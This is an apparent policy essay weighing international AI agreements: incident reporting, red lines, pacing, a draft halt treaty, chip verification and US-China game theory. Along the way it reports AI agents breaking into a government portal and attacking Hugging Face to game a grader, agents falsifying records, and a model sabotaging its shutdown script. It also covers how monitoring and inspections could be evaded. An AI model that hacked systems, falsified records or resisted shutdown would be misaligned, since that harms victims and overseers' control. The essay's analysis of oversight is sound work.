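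Monaco, for example, went on the "grey list" of countries under increased monitoring in June 2024 and agreed to a plan of reform. It then gave more resources to the office that analyses suspicious payments and imposed stronger penalties for breaking the rules. In June 2026 FATF (2026) judged the plan substantially complete and called for a visit to check that the reforms were real. Monaco came off the list on 30 October, according to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026).

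Many banks become cautious about customers from grey-listed countries, even though the FATF doesn't ask for extra checks on them and cannot fine anyone. For countries on its "black list" (currently Iran, North Korea and Myanmar), the FATF's *High-risk and other monitored jurisdictions* calls for extra checks and, in the worst cases, countermeasures. National laws give these calls force. Britain, for example, requires its financial firms to make extra checks on anyone established in a black-listed country, as HM Treasury's *Money Laundering Advisory Notice* (2026) explains.

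By October 2024 the FATF had reviewed 137 jurisdictions and publicly identified 112, of which 85 had reformed and left the process, according to *"Black and grey" lists*, a page from SAMIFIN, Madagascar's financial intelligence agency. That is about three-quarters of those identified, an impressive record for a body with no treaty. But this figure measures whether countries adopt the reforms the FATF wants. Nobody knows how much the reforms reduce money laundering, because criminals hide the amounts.

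The most common criticism is that the lists hurt poor countries. *The FATF Gains Momentum in Breaking Africa's Cycle of Grey Listing*, from the British security think tank RUSI, objects that uniform criteria ignore the gap between established and emerging financial systems. Listing can also make banks drop customers they consider risky, and RUSI's *FATF Greylisting and Financial Inclusion* warns that this may leave more people without an account. Morris, Howell and de Koker (2024) found more reassuring results on unintended harm, but add that causation and the effects on individual countries need more study. FATF (2024) responded to the criticism by focusing on richer countries and larger financial systems, and expected this to halve the number of low-capacity countries on its lists.

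Governments can also abuse the standards. The Philippines left the grey list in February 2025 after increasing its investigations of terrorist financing. *PH exits FATF grey list*, by the Philippine research group IBON, argues that the effort to leave the list harmed activists and journalists, because the authorities treated dissenters as terrorists. An AI body that rewarded governments for monitoring how people use models could encourage similar abuse.

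A comparable body for AI could review how countries supervise their laboratories and data centres, and list those where cloud companies never check who their customers are or don't remove hijacked machines. This would help against an agent that survives in the country with the weakest supervision, and it would make disguised access to hosted models harder to sell. It would work less well against published weights. In finance, listing hurts a country because its banks need foreign banks every day, but someone who has downloaded a model no longer needs anything from its developer.

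Another problem is that powerful countries can escape listing. In 2016 FATF reviewers gave the United States their lowest grade for its rules on identifying companies' real owners, but the FATF never put it on the grey list. An AI list that embarrassed small countries but spared the United States and China would miss the laboratories where the most capable agents run.

### The regimes side by side

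| Regime | Type of problem | Verification | Enforcement | Private actors | Like rogue agents? | Like leakage? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health regulations | Early warning of a spreading hazard | Governments' reports and the WHO's own searches | Almost none | Doctors and laboratories supply reports | Closely | Partly |
| Biological weapons ban | Weapon that grows from a small sample | None | Complaint to the Security Council | National laws bind them | Partly, for accidents | Closely |
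| Chemical weapons ban | Weapon that armies need in bulk | Declarations and inspections | Trade limits, Security Council | Factories admit inspectors | Partly | Partly |
| Montreal Protocol | Pollution that adds up | National reports and air samples | Trade limits, conditions on aid | Few producers, with substitutes to sell | Little | Partly |
| FATF | Weakest link | Reviews and visits by other members | Public lists, caution of banks | Banks do the daily checks | Partly | Closely for resold access, little for published weights |
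| Nuclear non-proliferation | Weapon that needs scarce material | Accounting and inspections | Sanctions, supply limits | Suppliers need export licences | Little | Partly |

The more successful regimes check governments' claims against independent evidence from inspectors, air samples or reviewers from other countries. Their members also control something outsiders continue to need, such as a market or access to banks. The ozone treaty and the FATF also help weaker countries comply, and both have changed their rules with experience. An AI agreement could copy much of this for frontier training, which depends on chips, but hardly any of it for models people have already downloaded.

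These regimes are a biased sample, however, because people remember the agreements that lasted. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the leading naval powers scrapped battleships, but Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave, and the limits lapsed two years later. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 tried to cut greenhouse gases as the Montreal Protocol had cut CFCs, with binding targets and help for poorer countries, yet global emissions kept rising. Kyoto had no trade measures against outsiders, and few cheap substitutes for fossil fuels existed at the time. Its failure may mean that the ozone treaty needed both to succeed, or only that CFCs were an easier problem.

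## What an agreement could require and how compliance could be checked

Proposed AI agreements range from a duty to report accidents to a worldwide halt that could last for decades. The more demanding ones generally need closer checking, because a government that gives up more has more to lose if others cheat. But a more demanding agreement doesn't always address more of the dangers.

### Incident notification

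A notification rule has to specify which incidents must be reported, how soon and to whom. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* proposes a standard definition of a critical AI safety incident. The definition would cover unauthorised removal of model weights, harmful autonomous cyberattacks, failures of biological safeguards, deception that gets around safety measures, behaviour outside intended limits and significant loss of control. Companies would have about 72 hours to report. Aviation and nuclear power already have similar rules, which GCSP says they adopted without waiting for a treaty.

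Suppose such a rule had applied to the Medicare breach. OpenAI would have had 72 hours to tell the US government, which would have had another 48 to tell a named official in Canberra. OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August, so Australia would have known by 17 August. The prime minister's office actually heard on 19 September. Australia would have had about another month to repair the portal, but the rule couldn't have shortened the eight weeks before OpenAI knew about the breach.

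The breach might also have fallen outside a narrow definition. Hashim writes that it is thought to be the first time an AI agent hacked into a government system on its own, but a company could have argued that the attack caused no harm, because OpenAI found no sign that the agent had seen patients' records. A definition that included "behaviour outside intended limits" would clearly cover the breach. It would probably also cover most of the incidents behind OpenAI's notices to more than 100 organisations, so governments would need staff to pick out the serious ones.

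OpenAI excused the delay by saying it wanted to give a full account, which is a good reason to require a short first notice with corrections to follow. ABC News' *OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia* (2026) appeared on 2 October, so a full account would have taken until at least October.

Compliance with a reporting requirement is hard to check because a government may not know that an unreported incident happened. It would have to rely on victims, employees or outside researchers to discover the incident later, and then punish the company for not reporting it. The drawbacks of reporting are small. It would cause some embarrassment, take some staff time, and create a risk that a notice describing an unrepaired flaw reaches a hacker. Reporting would help almost entirely with rogue agents, since a developer can report a theft of model weights only if it notices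 the theft.

*The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026) sets a similarly modest aim for talks between Washington and Beijing. Each side needs to see enough of what the other fears, and how it is responding, that suspicion doesn't become an excuse for reckless acceleration. Incident reports would provide some of that information.

### Red lines

A red line is a use or ability of AI that governments ban outright. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* proposes an international agreement on "clear and verifiable red lines", with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. The agreement would build on existing international frameworks and companies' voluntary commitments. The call lists dangers, from engineered pandemics to mass unemployment, but leaves governments to choose the red lines.

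As of early December 2026, governments have no such agreement and will almost certainly miss the deadline, which is less than four weeks away. The UN's dialogue on AI governance doesn't meet again until May 2027, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), and Britain's proposed Manchester Compact is also planned for 2027.

Some red lines would forbid a use, such as letting AI control nuclear weapons, which the United States and China renounced in 2024. Countries give up little by making such a promise, but outsiders can't easily check it. Other red lines would forbid an ability, such as a model's ability to copy itself to new computers and keep running there. Testers could help check for this ability with tests like RepliBench.

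Developers can't confidently predict what a model will be able to do before they train it, so they may discover that it crosses a red line only when its weights already exist and could be stolen. A red line can also come too late. Models now on sale can take over a well-protected simulated network when their safeguards are off, so banning that ability would mean withdrawing products, including ones that defenders use.

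Red lines could reach both dangers, but only if governments enforced them before release.

### Security standards and release rules

To limit leakage, governments could agree that their developers must guard the weights of frontier models to a common standard, such as RAND's level 4, and must not publish a model before it has passed agreed tests. Existing proposals cover parts of this. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, wants US agencies to write guidelines for protecting weights and test them in a government facility. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the United States work with China on standards for open weights, starting with models that could help someone make biological or similar weapons.

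Auditors can check security by inspecting a company's systems and hiring hackers to attack them. Publishing a model in breach of the rules is the easiest violation to detect, because anyone can download the model. It is also the hardest to undo, so models have to be checked before release, and a testing institute in each country would need access to them while they are still unpublished.

An agreement could delay the release of open-weights models rather than ban them. Anthropic has said that it "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Governments could require developers to give software makers access to any model that is good at hacking, then wait several months before releasing its weights. That would give defenders a head start like the one they got from Anthropic's restricted release in April, and much longer than Z.ai's two weeks. The delay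 would help less with biology, where defenders need more time. The main drawback is that hospitals, researchers and poorer countries that depend on open models would get them later.

Governments also have mixed motives about security. Some of the governments that would sign the agreement employ thieves that a level 4 defence has to keep out. Keeping spies out of a laboratory also removes a way to discover whether it is breaking another part of the agreement.

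### Pacing

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted its part in the attack on Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that their companies could be close to automating AI research, and asked the US government to support international work on ways to deliberately slow that automation. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that senior executives had signed the letter. By 2 August, 1,324 people had signed, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter as companies, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

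The signatories wanted the means to slow down if necessary, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes Altman making a similar point, that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society has time to harden itself against new abilities.

IFP considers "pacing" vague and proposes a conditional meaning. Experts would first specify which kinds of automated AI research pose severe risks, and at what level they do so. If a company passed that level, the government would give it incentives to move chips and staff to other work, such as selling existing models more widely or making further automation safer. Capabilities might still improve much faster than they do today.

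Amodei's three-step plan from September begins with evaluators inside each company, continues with coordination among democracies and ends with an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. The evaluators, from groups such as METR, would check that a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine its training methods as well as its finished models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place in banks.

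The first step, embedding evaluators, is the most developed. Anthropic committed to this immediately and had begun working with evaluators by November, as Amodei (2026) reports in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Embedded evaluators would have a great advantage over the investigators who had six days at OpenAI in the summer, because they could watch a model's training from the start. They could still miss things if agents falsified their records, as some of the July agents did.

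The third step, making pacing international, is the vaguest. In the November essay, Amodei wants the United States to seek coordination with China on safety while keeping its export controls. He also outlines an American law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing. Such a law could come first and show other governments that the checks work.

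Pacing mainly addresses rogue agents, since developers would use the time to make models more obedient and sandboxes more secure. Amodei thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little because researchers couldn't have learned much about controlling strong models from the weak ones they had then. Pacing would also delay the next dangerous open model if its developer took part. However, everyone would wait longer for the benefits of AI, and a rival that didn't take part would catch up.

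### Wagman's pact without trust

Shlomit Wagman, who used to chair the FATF's risk group and Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, has a proposal for that last problem. In May 2026, Wagman (2026) called for people with experience of turning shared risk into binding commitments between parties that distrust each other. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026), published in September, explains what those commitments could be.

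She starts from the premise that slowing down is rational for either country only if it is confident enough that the other is slowing down too. The two need to agree on which catastrophes to avoid, but not on privacy, censorship or military AI. Neither gains from losing control of a system that can copy itself, evade oversight or help someone cause a biological disaster.

Under her proposal, the two countries would agree on warning signs and on which development steps must slow or pause when the signs appear, rather than on a permanent speed limit. One sign would be rapid growth in the share of AI research that AI does by itself. Others would include more sophisticated attempts to manipulate tests, an unusual jump in chip use, and methods that make it harder for people to see what an AI system is doing.

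Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible. Compliance is still the better choice if cheating is likely enough to be detected and the resulting loss is large enough. Suppose a cheat gains *G* if undetected and loses *L* if detected, and the chance of detection is *p*. Cheating leaves the cheat worse off on average if *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*G*. The loss therefore has to be more than a ninth of the gain if the chance of detection is 90%, and more than four times the gain if it is 20%.

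Imperfect inspections are much more useful than critics often acknowledge, provided that the gain from cheating is limited. If a government believed that the first superintelligence would give it lasting dominance, hardly any penalty would be large enough to deter it. The United States and China could each resume the race if the other cheated, but no one could impose any other very heavy penalty on either of them. Early detection might then matter more than punishment, because a government caught in its first month of cheating would have gained only a month.

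Countries would also disagree about the warning signs. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face to learn about a grader, which looks very much like an attempt to manipulate a test. Under Wagman's pact, China could have demanded that OpenAI pause in July, and the United States could have replied that a badly designed test was to blame. The countries would need to agree in advance on the measurements and who takes them.

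### A halt

Amodei calls a halt "both infeasible and undesirable", but the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, considers it the only acceptable policy. Scher and three other MIRI researchers published the draft treaty mentioned above in November 2025. They argue that nobody knows how to make a superintelligence safe, and that even a 10% chance of human extinction would be far more risk than governments accept from any other technology. They also think the halt has to be worldwide, because a Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause.

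The draft measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual sums that chips carry out when they train a model. It sets three limits:

- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, a trillion trillion operations, training a new model is forbidden.
- Above 10²³ FLOP, further training of an existing model is forbidden.
- Between 10²² and those limits, training needs the approval of American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and developers may use only methods on an approved list.

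The drafters count between 50 and 100 models that already exceeded the highest limit, 10²⁴ FLOP, by the middle of 2025. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open model from 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. The drafters chose a low limit because nobody knows at what scale models become dangerous. The treaty body could make exceptions, for example for self-driving cars or medicine, and people could keep using existing models.

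The draft treaty would require owners to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory onwards, and countries outside the treaty could not buy any. The draft would also ban research that would make general AI models more capable or cheaper to train, as well as the design of more efficient AI chips.

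Members would first impose sanctions on a country that broke the rules, or on one outside the treaty that tried to build superintelligence. As a last resort, they could sabotage its computers, seize its chips or bomb its data centres, and the other members would promise not to retaliate. This would write the threat behind MAIM into a treaty and require attackers to state publicly what the target was and when the attacks would end. A member could leave only after giving 12 months' notice and surrendering or disabling its large clusters.

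The halt would last until researchers had a strong record of solving the relevant safety problems, which could take decades. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the world would forgo benefits, the United States would give up its lead, inspections might expose secrets, and governments could abuse their new surveillance powers. They also say the political will doesn't exist, so they describe a path that starts with declarations and secure communication channels, then adds advance notice of large training runs, and sets binding limits only later.

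### Finding the chips

Any limit on training, whether meant to pace it or halt it, depends on knowing where the chips are. Under the MIRI draft, each country would have 120 days to register its large clusters and would update the register at least every 90 days. Inspectors would compare the register with manufacturers' sales records, since a few companies make nearly all AI chips.

Large sites are hard to hide. An H100 draws about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts, excluding cooling. Satellites can detect the power lines and the heat. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies to find sites with as few as 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and think that finding clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. Smuggling makes chips harder to find because sales records don't show where they ended up. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers had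 already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

### How long a hidden cluster would need

Once inspectors know the size of a cluster, they can estimate how much training it can do by multiplying the number of chips by the operations each performs per second and by the time available. The drafters assume that an H100 manages about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, half of its maximum at low precision.

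A secret cluster of 1,000 H100s could perform 9.9 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, so it would reach 10²⁴ operations in about 1.01 million seconds, or 11.7 days. At half the assumed efficiency, it would take a little over 23 days.

| H100s in the cluster | Time to reach 10²² FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 11.7 days |
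| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours |

At the 2025 price, 1,000 H100 chips would cost about $31 million, a small sum for a government. The drafters plan for inspectors to find every cluster of more than 1,000 H100s by the tenth day of the treaty and every cluster of more than 100 by the hundredth day. A cluster of 900 chips could pass the limit in 13 days, nearly three months before inspectors were due to find it.

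Inspectors have a poor chance of detecting a secret training run just above the draft's limit. This is less alarming than it looks, because the limit is low enough that such a run would produce a weaker model than many that people can already download. They have a good chance of detecting a secret frontier project. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take the cluster of 1,000 chips more than three years, and a government that wanted to finish sooner would need a site large enough for satellites to see.

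### What the chips were doing

A declared data centre looks the same whether it is serving customers or training a forbidden model. To tell the difference, inspectors could measure its power use and the traffic between its chips. With 2025 methods, training a model required much faster connections between chips than running a finished one, so a treaty could allow only slow connections.

Inspectors could also ask the operator to declare each job, then repeat some of the jobs themselves on a computer they trust. They wouldn't need to repeat many. If an operator lied about 1% of its jobs, inspectors who repeated 300 at random would have a 95% chance of including at least one of the false ones. But this works only if the record of jobs is complete, so engineers want devices on the network cables that log everything passing through.

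*AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, by Amodo, a company that develops verification equipment, reports on two pilots in the summer of 2026. Amodo is building a system to repeat jobs from a rack of Nvidia chips. Lucid Computing, a start-up, runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks and publishes the results, including the failures. Amodo benefits from optimism about verification, but its claims are modest, since it describes pilots and components, not a finished system.

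| Method | What it could show | State of the method |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images, power and sales records | Where large clusters are | In use |
| Inspectors, seals and cameras | That declared chips stay in place | Routine at nuclear sites, new for AI |
| Slow connections between chips | That a cluster can't train large models | Possible now, untested in a treaty |
| Repeating declared jobs | That the operator told the truth | Pilots |
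| Locks and meters inside chips | What chips do, from a distance | Research, perhaps two to five years from being secure |
| Monitoring what a running model works on | Whether AI is doing forbidden research | Companies check for some misuse, reliability unclear |

IFP recommends that the US government and industry set up test sites and arrange for a fully verifiable data centre to be built, and that philanthropists pay for prize competitions. These steps would be useful whichever agreement governments eventually prefer.

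The most urgent gap is now in monitoring what running models work on. The MIRI draft concentrates on training because in August 2025 it was not obvious that existing models could advance AI research much on their own. The drafters warned that if such models appeared, inspectors would also have to monitor what models do after training, using more intrusive methods. By July 2026, employees of the leading companies believed that automated AI research could be close. A treaty that now allowed unlimited use of existing models might let those models look for better ways to build AI.

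### Secrets and hidden sites

Companies will not want foreign inspectors to see their model weights or customers' data, and armies will not want inspectors in their data centres at all. Amodo proposes that the parties agree on a short list of claims, such as "these chips only ran finished models", and give inspectors only the information needed to check them. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors would read code and data at the site but could not take storage devices away. They could also be given less access to sensitive facilities, though each of these limits creates an opportunity to cheat as well as protecting secrets.

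Checks at declared sites reveal nothing about undeclared ones, so the draft agreement also relies on spying, interviews with engineers, and whistleblowers. Members would offer whistleblowers asylum. Members could also demand a challenge inspection, with access within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year in any one country.

A serious weakness of the draft is that a challenge inspection needs the consent of every member of the treaty's executive council. The first members are the United States and China, so each could veto an inspection of its own territory. The drafters want both countries to keep gathering their own intelligence, so a veto would at least look suspicious. But governments have avoided demanding challenge inspections even under the chemical weapons treaty, which lets any member demand one. If China and the United States would join only with the consent rule, the agreement would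 depend more on their intelligence agencies than on inspections.

### When algorithms improve

A limit in FLOP also becomes less effective over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the training compute needed for a given level of ability falls to a third every year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take about 3.7 × 10²² in three years and 1.2 × 10²² in four. Sixteen H100s, which the draft leaves unmonitored, would need two years to train that model today, but only 27 days three years from now and 9 days four years from now.

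Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed for training by a factor of about seven, equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress. Inspectors would get little warning of another such invention.

The drafters agree with this objection, which is why they would ban the research. If the treaty limited only chips, inspectors would have to search for ever smaller clusters, eventually monitoring home computers, which the drafters consider wrong and impractical. They would also let the treaty body lower the limits quickly when tests showed that smaller training runs produced more capable models.

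The drafters think a research ban is enforceable because it would depend on few people. The leading companies employ perhaps 5,000 technical staff, and only some hundreds may be critical. Members could interview them, keep track of their jobs and place auditors in certain organisations. This reply is consistent, but it shifts the agreement from limits on chips, which are fairly easy to check, to limits on research, which are much harder to check. A secret project might need only a few researchers and ordinary computers, as the drafters admit, and AI models could do part of the work. A research ban might slow progress considerably, since most scientists obey the law and want to publish, but it probably couldn't keep a limit stable for decades.

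The erosion matters less for a pacing agreement, which is meant to gain a year or two for safety work. Governments could revise the limits as they went along.

### Matching the remedy to the danger

Two cases show how differently the proposals would work: a group of agents like OpenAI's in July, and a criminal who has downloaded an open model.

| Proposal | Agents like those of July | A criminal with a downloaded model |
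|---|---|---|
| Incident notification | The victim learns sooner who can stop them | Almost no help |
| Red lines | Tests might reveal the danger before the agents run | Help only if the model failed a test before release |
| Security and release rules | Make it harder for an agent to take its own weights | Help only before release |
| Pacing | More time to improve sandboxes and monitoring | A longer wait for the next, stronger model |
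| A halt | No stronger successors | No large-scale retraining, but the model still runs |

Limits on chips are least useful against models that already exist. Scher and colleagues concede that nobody can prevent people from using weights that developers have released. Their cap on further training would stop a group from turning an old model into a much better one, but not from removing a model's refusals, which probably takes far less than the 10²² FLOP that the draft permits without oversight. The cap also doesn't apply to running a small copied model, and 16 unmonitored chips are more than enough for that.

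A halt that began in July wouldn't have prevented that month's attack, because OpenAI had already trained the models. Better sandboxes would have done more to prevent it. But monitoring data centres might help detect rogue agents, even though it wasn't designed for that purpose. If operators had to declare every job on large clusters, an agent that had installed itself there would show up as an undeclared job. It could still hide on smaller machines, where it would have less computing power and could run fewer copies.

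## What stands between the United States and China

Almost every frontier model comes from the United States or China, so a limit on frontier development would have little effect unless both governments accepted it. Both countries might be better off if neither raced, but each might still have good reason to race. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps explain when this happens.

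### Two games with the same players

Suppose each government can either race towards more capable AI or restrain its developers. The table shows how much each government values each outcome, with the American score first. The numbers are invented.

| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US restrains** | 6, 6 | 2, 8 |
| **US races** | 8, 2 | 4, 4 |

The United States and China face a prisoner's dilemma over whether to restrain their AI developers. If China restrains its developers, the United States gets a payoff of 8 by racing and 6 by restraint. If China races, the United States gets 4 by racing and 2 by restraint. Each country does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 4, even though each would get 6 if both showed restraint. Promises alone don't help, because each side gains by breaking them.

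Now suppose that racing can also lead to a loss of control that would hurt both countries equally, whichever one caused it. If the chance of this is 15% when one country races and 20% when both do, and the damage to each is 20 points, each country's expected loss is 3 points in the first case and 4 in the second.

| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US restrains** | 6, 6 | −1, 5 |
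| **US races** | 5, −1 | 0, 0 |

The result is an assurance game. If China restrains its developers, the United States now does better by doing the same. If China races, the United States still prefers to race, because China's racing already creates most of the danger and joining in at least keeps the United States from falling behind. Mutual restraint and a race are both stable, and the outcome depends on what each side expects of the other. With these numbers, a government does better by restraining its developers if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same.

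The more damage governments expect, the less trust they need in each other for restraint to be the better choice. At 30 points of damage, a one-in-six chance that the other side will show restraint is enough. Above 40 points, restraint is better whatever the other side does, and below about 13 the game is a prisoner's dilemma again.

A bigger prize has the opposite effect. If a country that raced alone could expect 12 points instead of 8, perhaps because the first superintelligence would give it lasting dominance, it would still have 9 after subtracting the expected loss, more than the 6 it gets from mutual restraint. Both countries would then race even if they fully trusted each other.

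Both governments also have to believe in the danger. If Chinese leaders estimated the damage at only 10 points, they would race whatever the United States did, and the American government would race too if it knew this.

### Which game fits

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the United States and China are in an assurance game, which they call a trust dilemma. They start from the belief, held by advocates of a race, that superintelligence would let its owner defeat any other country's armed forces. They argue that such a system would also threaten its own country if it escaped control, give rivals who saw it coming a reason to attack first, and give whoever ran it enormous power at home.

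This is a good reply to people who want an American crash programme to build superintelligence. It is less effective against a government that sees AI as an ordinary source of wealth and military strength, because that government expects neither a decisive advantage nor a shared disaster. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that this view of AI was closer to the dominant one in American politics when they wrote. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds that only Washington appears to promote the story of a race to superintelligence. Chinese leaders may therefore value superintelligence less than American hawks assume, although a government can race without announcing it.

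Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, built a fuller model in which one country is ahead and nobody is sure that superintelligence is possible. Racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure they base on surveys of AI researchers. Depending on how bad each government thinks a catastrophe would be, the model has four possible outcomes:

- Both countries pause.
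- Both race.
- Both would pause, but only if each trusted the other to do so.
- The leader pauses and the country behind it races to catch up.

Countries are most likely to be forced into a race when they are nearly level. A joint pause is easier when winning would bring a smaller advantage, or when there is moderate doubt about whether anyone can win.

Roussel and colleagues believe that the perceived harm from losing control is rising, which would make a pause more likely. They cite open letters and opinion polls, including a poll in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. But polls of Americans are only weak evidence of Trump's beliefs and no evidence of Xi's. Two of the seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban.

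### The American position

The Trump administration wants the United States to stay ahead in AI. In his foreword to the White House's AI policy plan, *Winning the Race* (2025), Trump described "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" as a matter of national security. He has taken the same position in front of Xi. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports that Trump resisted curbs on AI when Xi visited the White House in September. According to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), he warned in November that regulation could hamper innovation.

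At home, the administration prefers voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, four days after Xi's visit ended, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. "Super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI in general, so the accord isn't specifically about superhuman systems. Its main elements are internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*).

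Reuters reported on 3 December that the companies had agreed to form safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors may have to start before the standards exist.

Good auditors could catch lapses like the ones behind the attack on Hugging Face. But the accord gives American diplomats little to offer China, because the White House can't credibly promise that companies will do what they have only volunteered to do. If Congress turned the commitments into law, American negotiators could offer them in exchange for similar Chinese rules.

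### The Chinese position

Chinese leaders talk about limits more readily. At both the September and November meetings, Xi called for AI to stay under human control. China had already used this language in its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, in which it also objected to exclusive groups and unilateral measures that obstruct other countries' AI development. The United States had introduced broad controls on chip exports to China a year earlier.

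In July 2025, the same week the White House published its plan, Premier Li Qiang presented a Global AI Governance Action Plan in Shanghai and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. Its stated purposes include international cooperation and technology sharing.

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) see the proposed body as a way for China to write the rules and acquire technology. Their article, *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, was published by the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank, and they disclose that Anthropic's Claude largely wrote this part of it. China would probably gain influence from a body it had founded. But a country that is behind has reason to want shared technology whether or not it plans to cheat, so outsiders can infer little about China's intentions from the proposal.

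China's actions are harder to reconcile with its statements. Chinese companies have published the weights of capable models, and the government has not stopped them.

Beijing is also suspicious of American motives. Thorbecke reports that Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster, warned before the September talks that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise. The warning is consistent with the objections of 2023, though it isn't a formal statement of policy.

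### What is in writing and what officials said

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting. Official talks on AI safety then lapsed until 2026.

China's written record of the September 2026 visit is Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The seventh item sets up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and an AI dialogue, with the next exchange due in November. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* confirms that both governments announced the channel.

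The governments didn't settle on a name for the talks. According to CBS News, the White House said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) gives the American name as the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", but Xinhua's list uses "AI" throughout. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said the meeting had produced "no specific new AI developments" (Mills, 2026, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*).

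The Chinese text doesn't define an AI incident, set a deadline or specify who must report one. If an American company's agent broke into a Chinese hospital's network, the text wouldn't make clear whether Washington had to tell Beijing. Even so, a working channel would let the two governments talk before either decided that the other had attacked it.

The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed to establish minimum guardrails and discussed superintelligence without specifically defining it. The best-known result came out a day later in a television interview with the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he said the presidents had agreed that humans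 should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks.

| Meeting | In writing | Said by officials |
|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans control the decision to use nuclear weapons | – |
| Washington, September 2026 | An AI dialogue, an incident channel, a promised memorandum on military crises | The leaders agreed on the term "super intelligence" (White House) |
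| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Nothing on military AI | Guardrails (Trump), humans involved in all military decisions (Bessent) |

### Fear of cheating

Dodge and Hochberg expect China to sign an AI treaty with the intention of breaking it. They argue that American companies would have to obey because courts would enforce the rules, while the Communist Party would make sure that nobody enforced them in China. They compare this with Germany's violations of the Versailles Treaty, which other governments knew about and failed to punish, and with Soviet violations of arms treaties. In the terms of the second table, they put the chance of Chinese restraint near zero. If they are right, racing is the better choice for the United States even in an assurance game.

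They also doubt that inspectors could change this, because the same model can draft a legal brief or a phishing campaign, which leaves inspectors nothing to count. That is a good argument against policing how people use AI, but a weaker one against limiting frontier training, which takes large sites that are hard to hide. They would instead deny China advanced chips and cloud access and extend the controls to chips already sold, which also depends on knowing where the chips are. A government that could enforce such an embargo could also learn a good deal about whether China was keeping a treaty.

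Some of Dodge and Hochberg's evidence supports restraint. They cite tests in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a script meant to shut it down in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 when researchers had explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. They acknowledge that the tests were contrived, but still take the results as a sign that AI systems resist control. Anyone who reads the results that way should expect a race to do more harm, yet Dodge and Hochberg recommend going as fast as possible.

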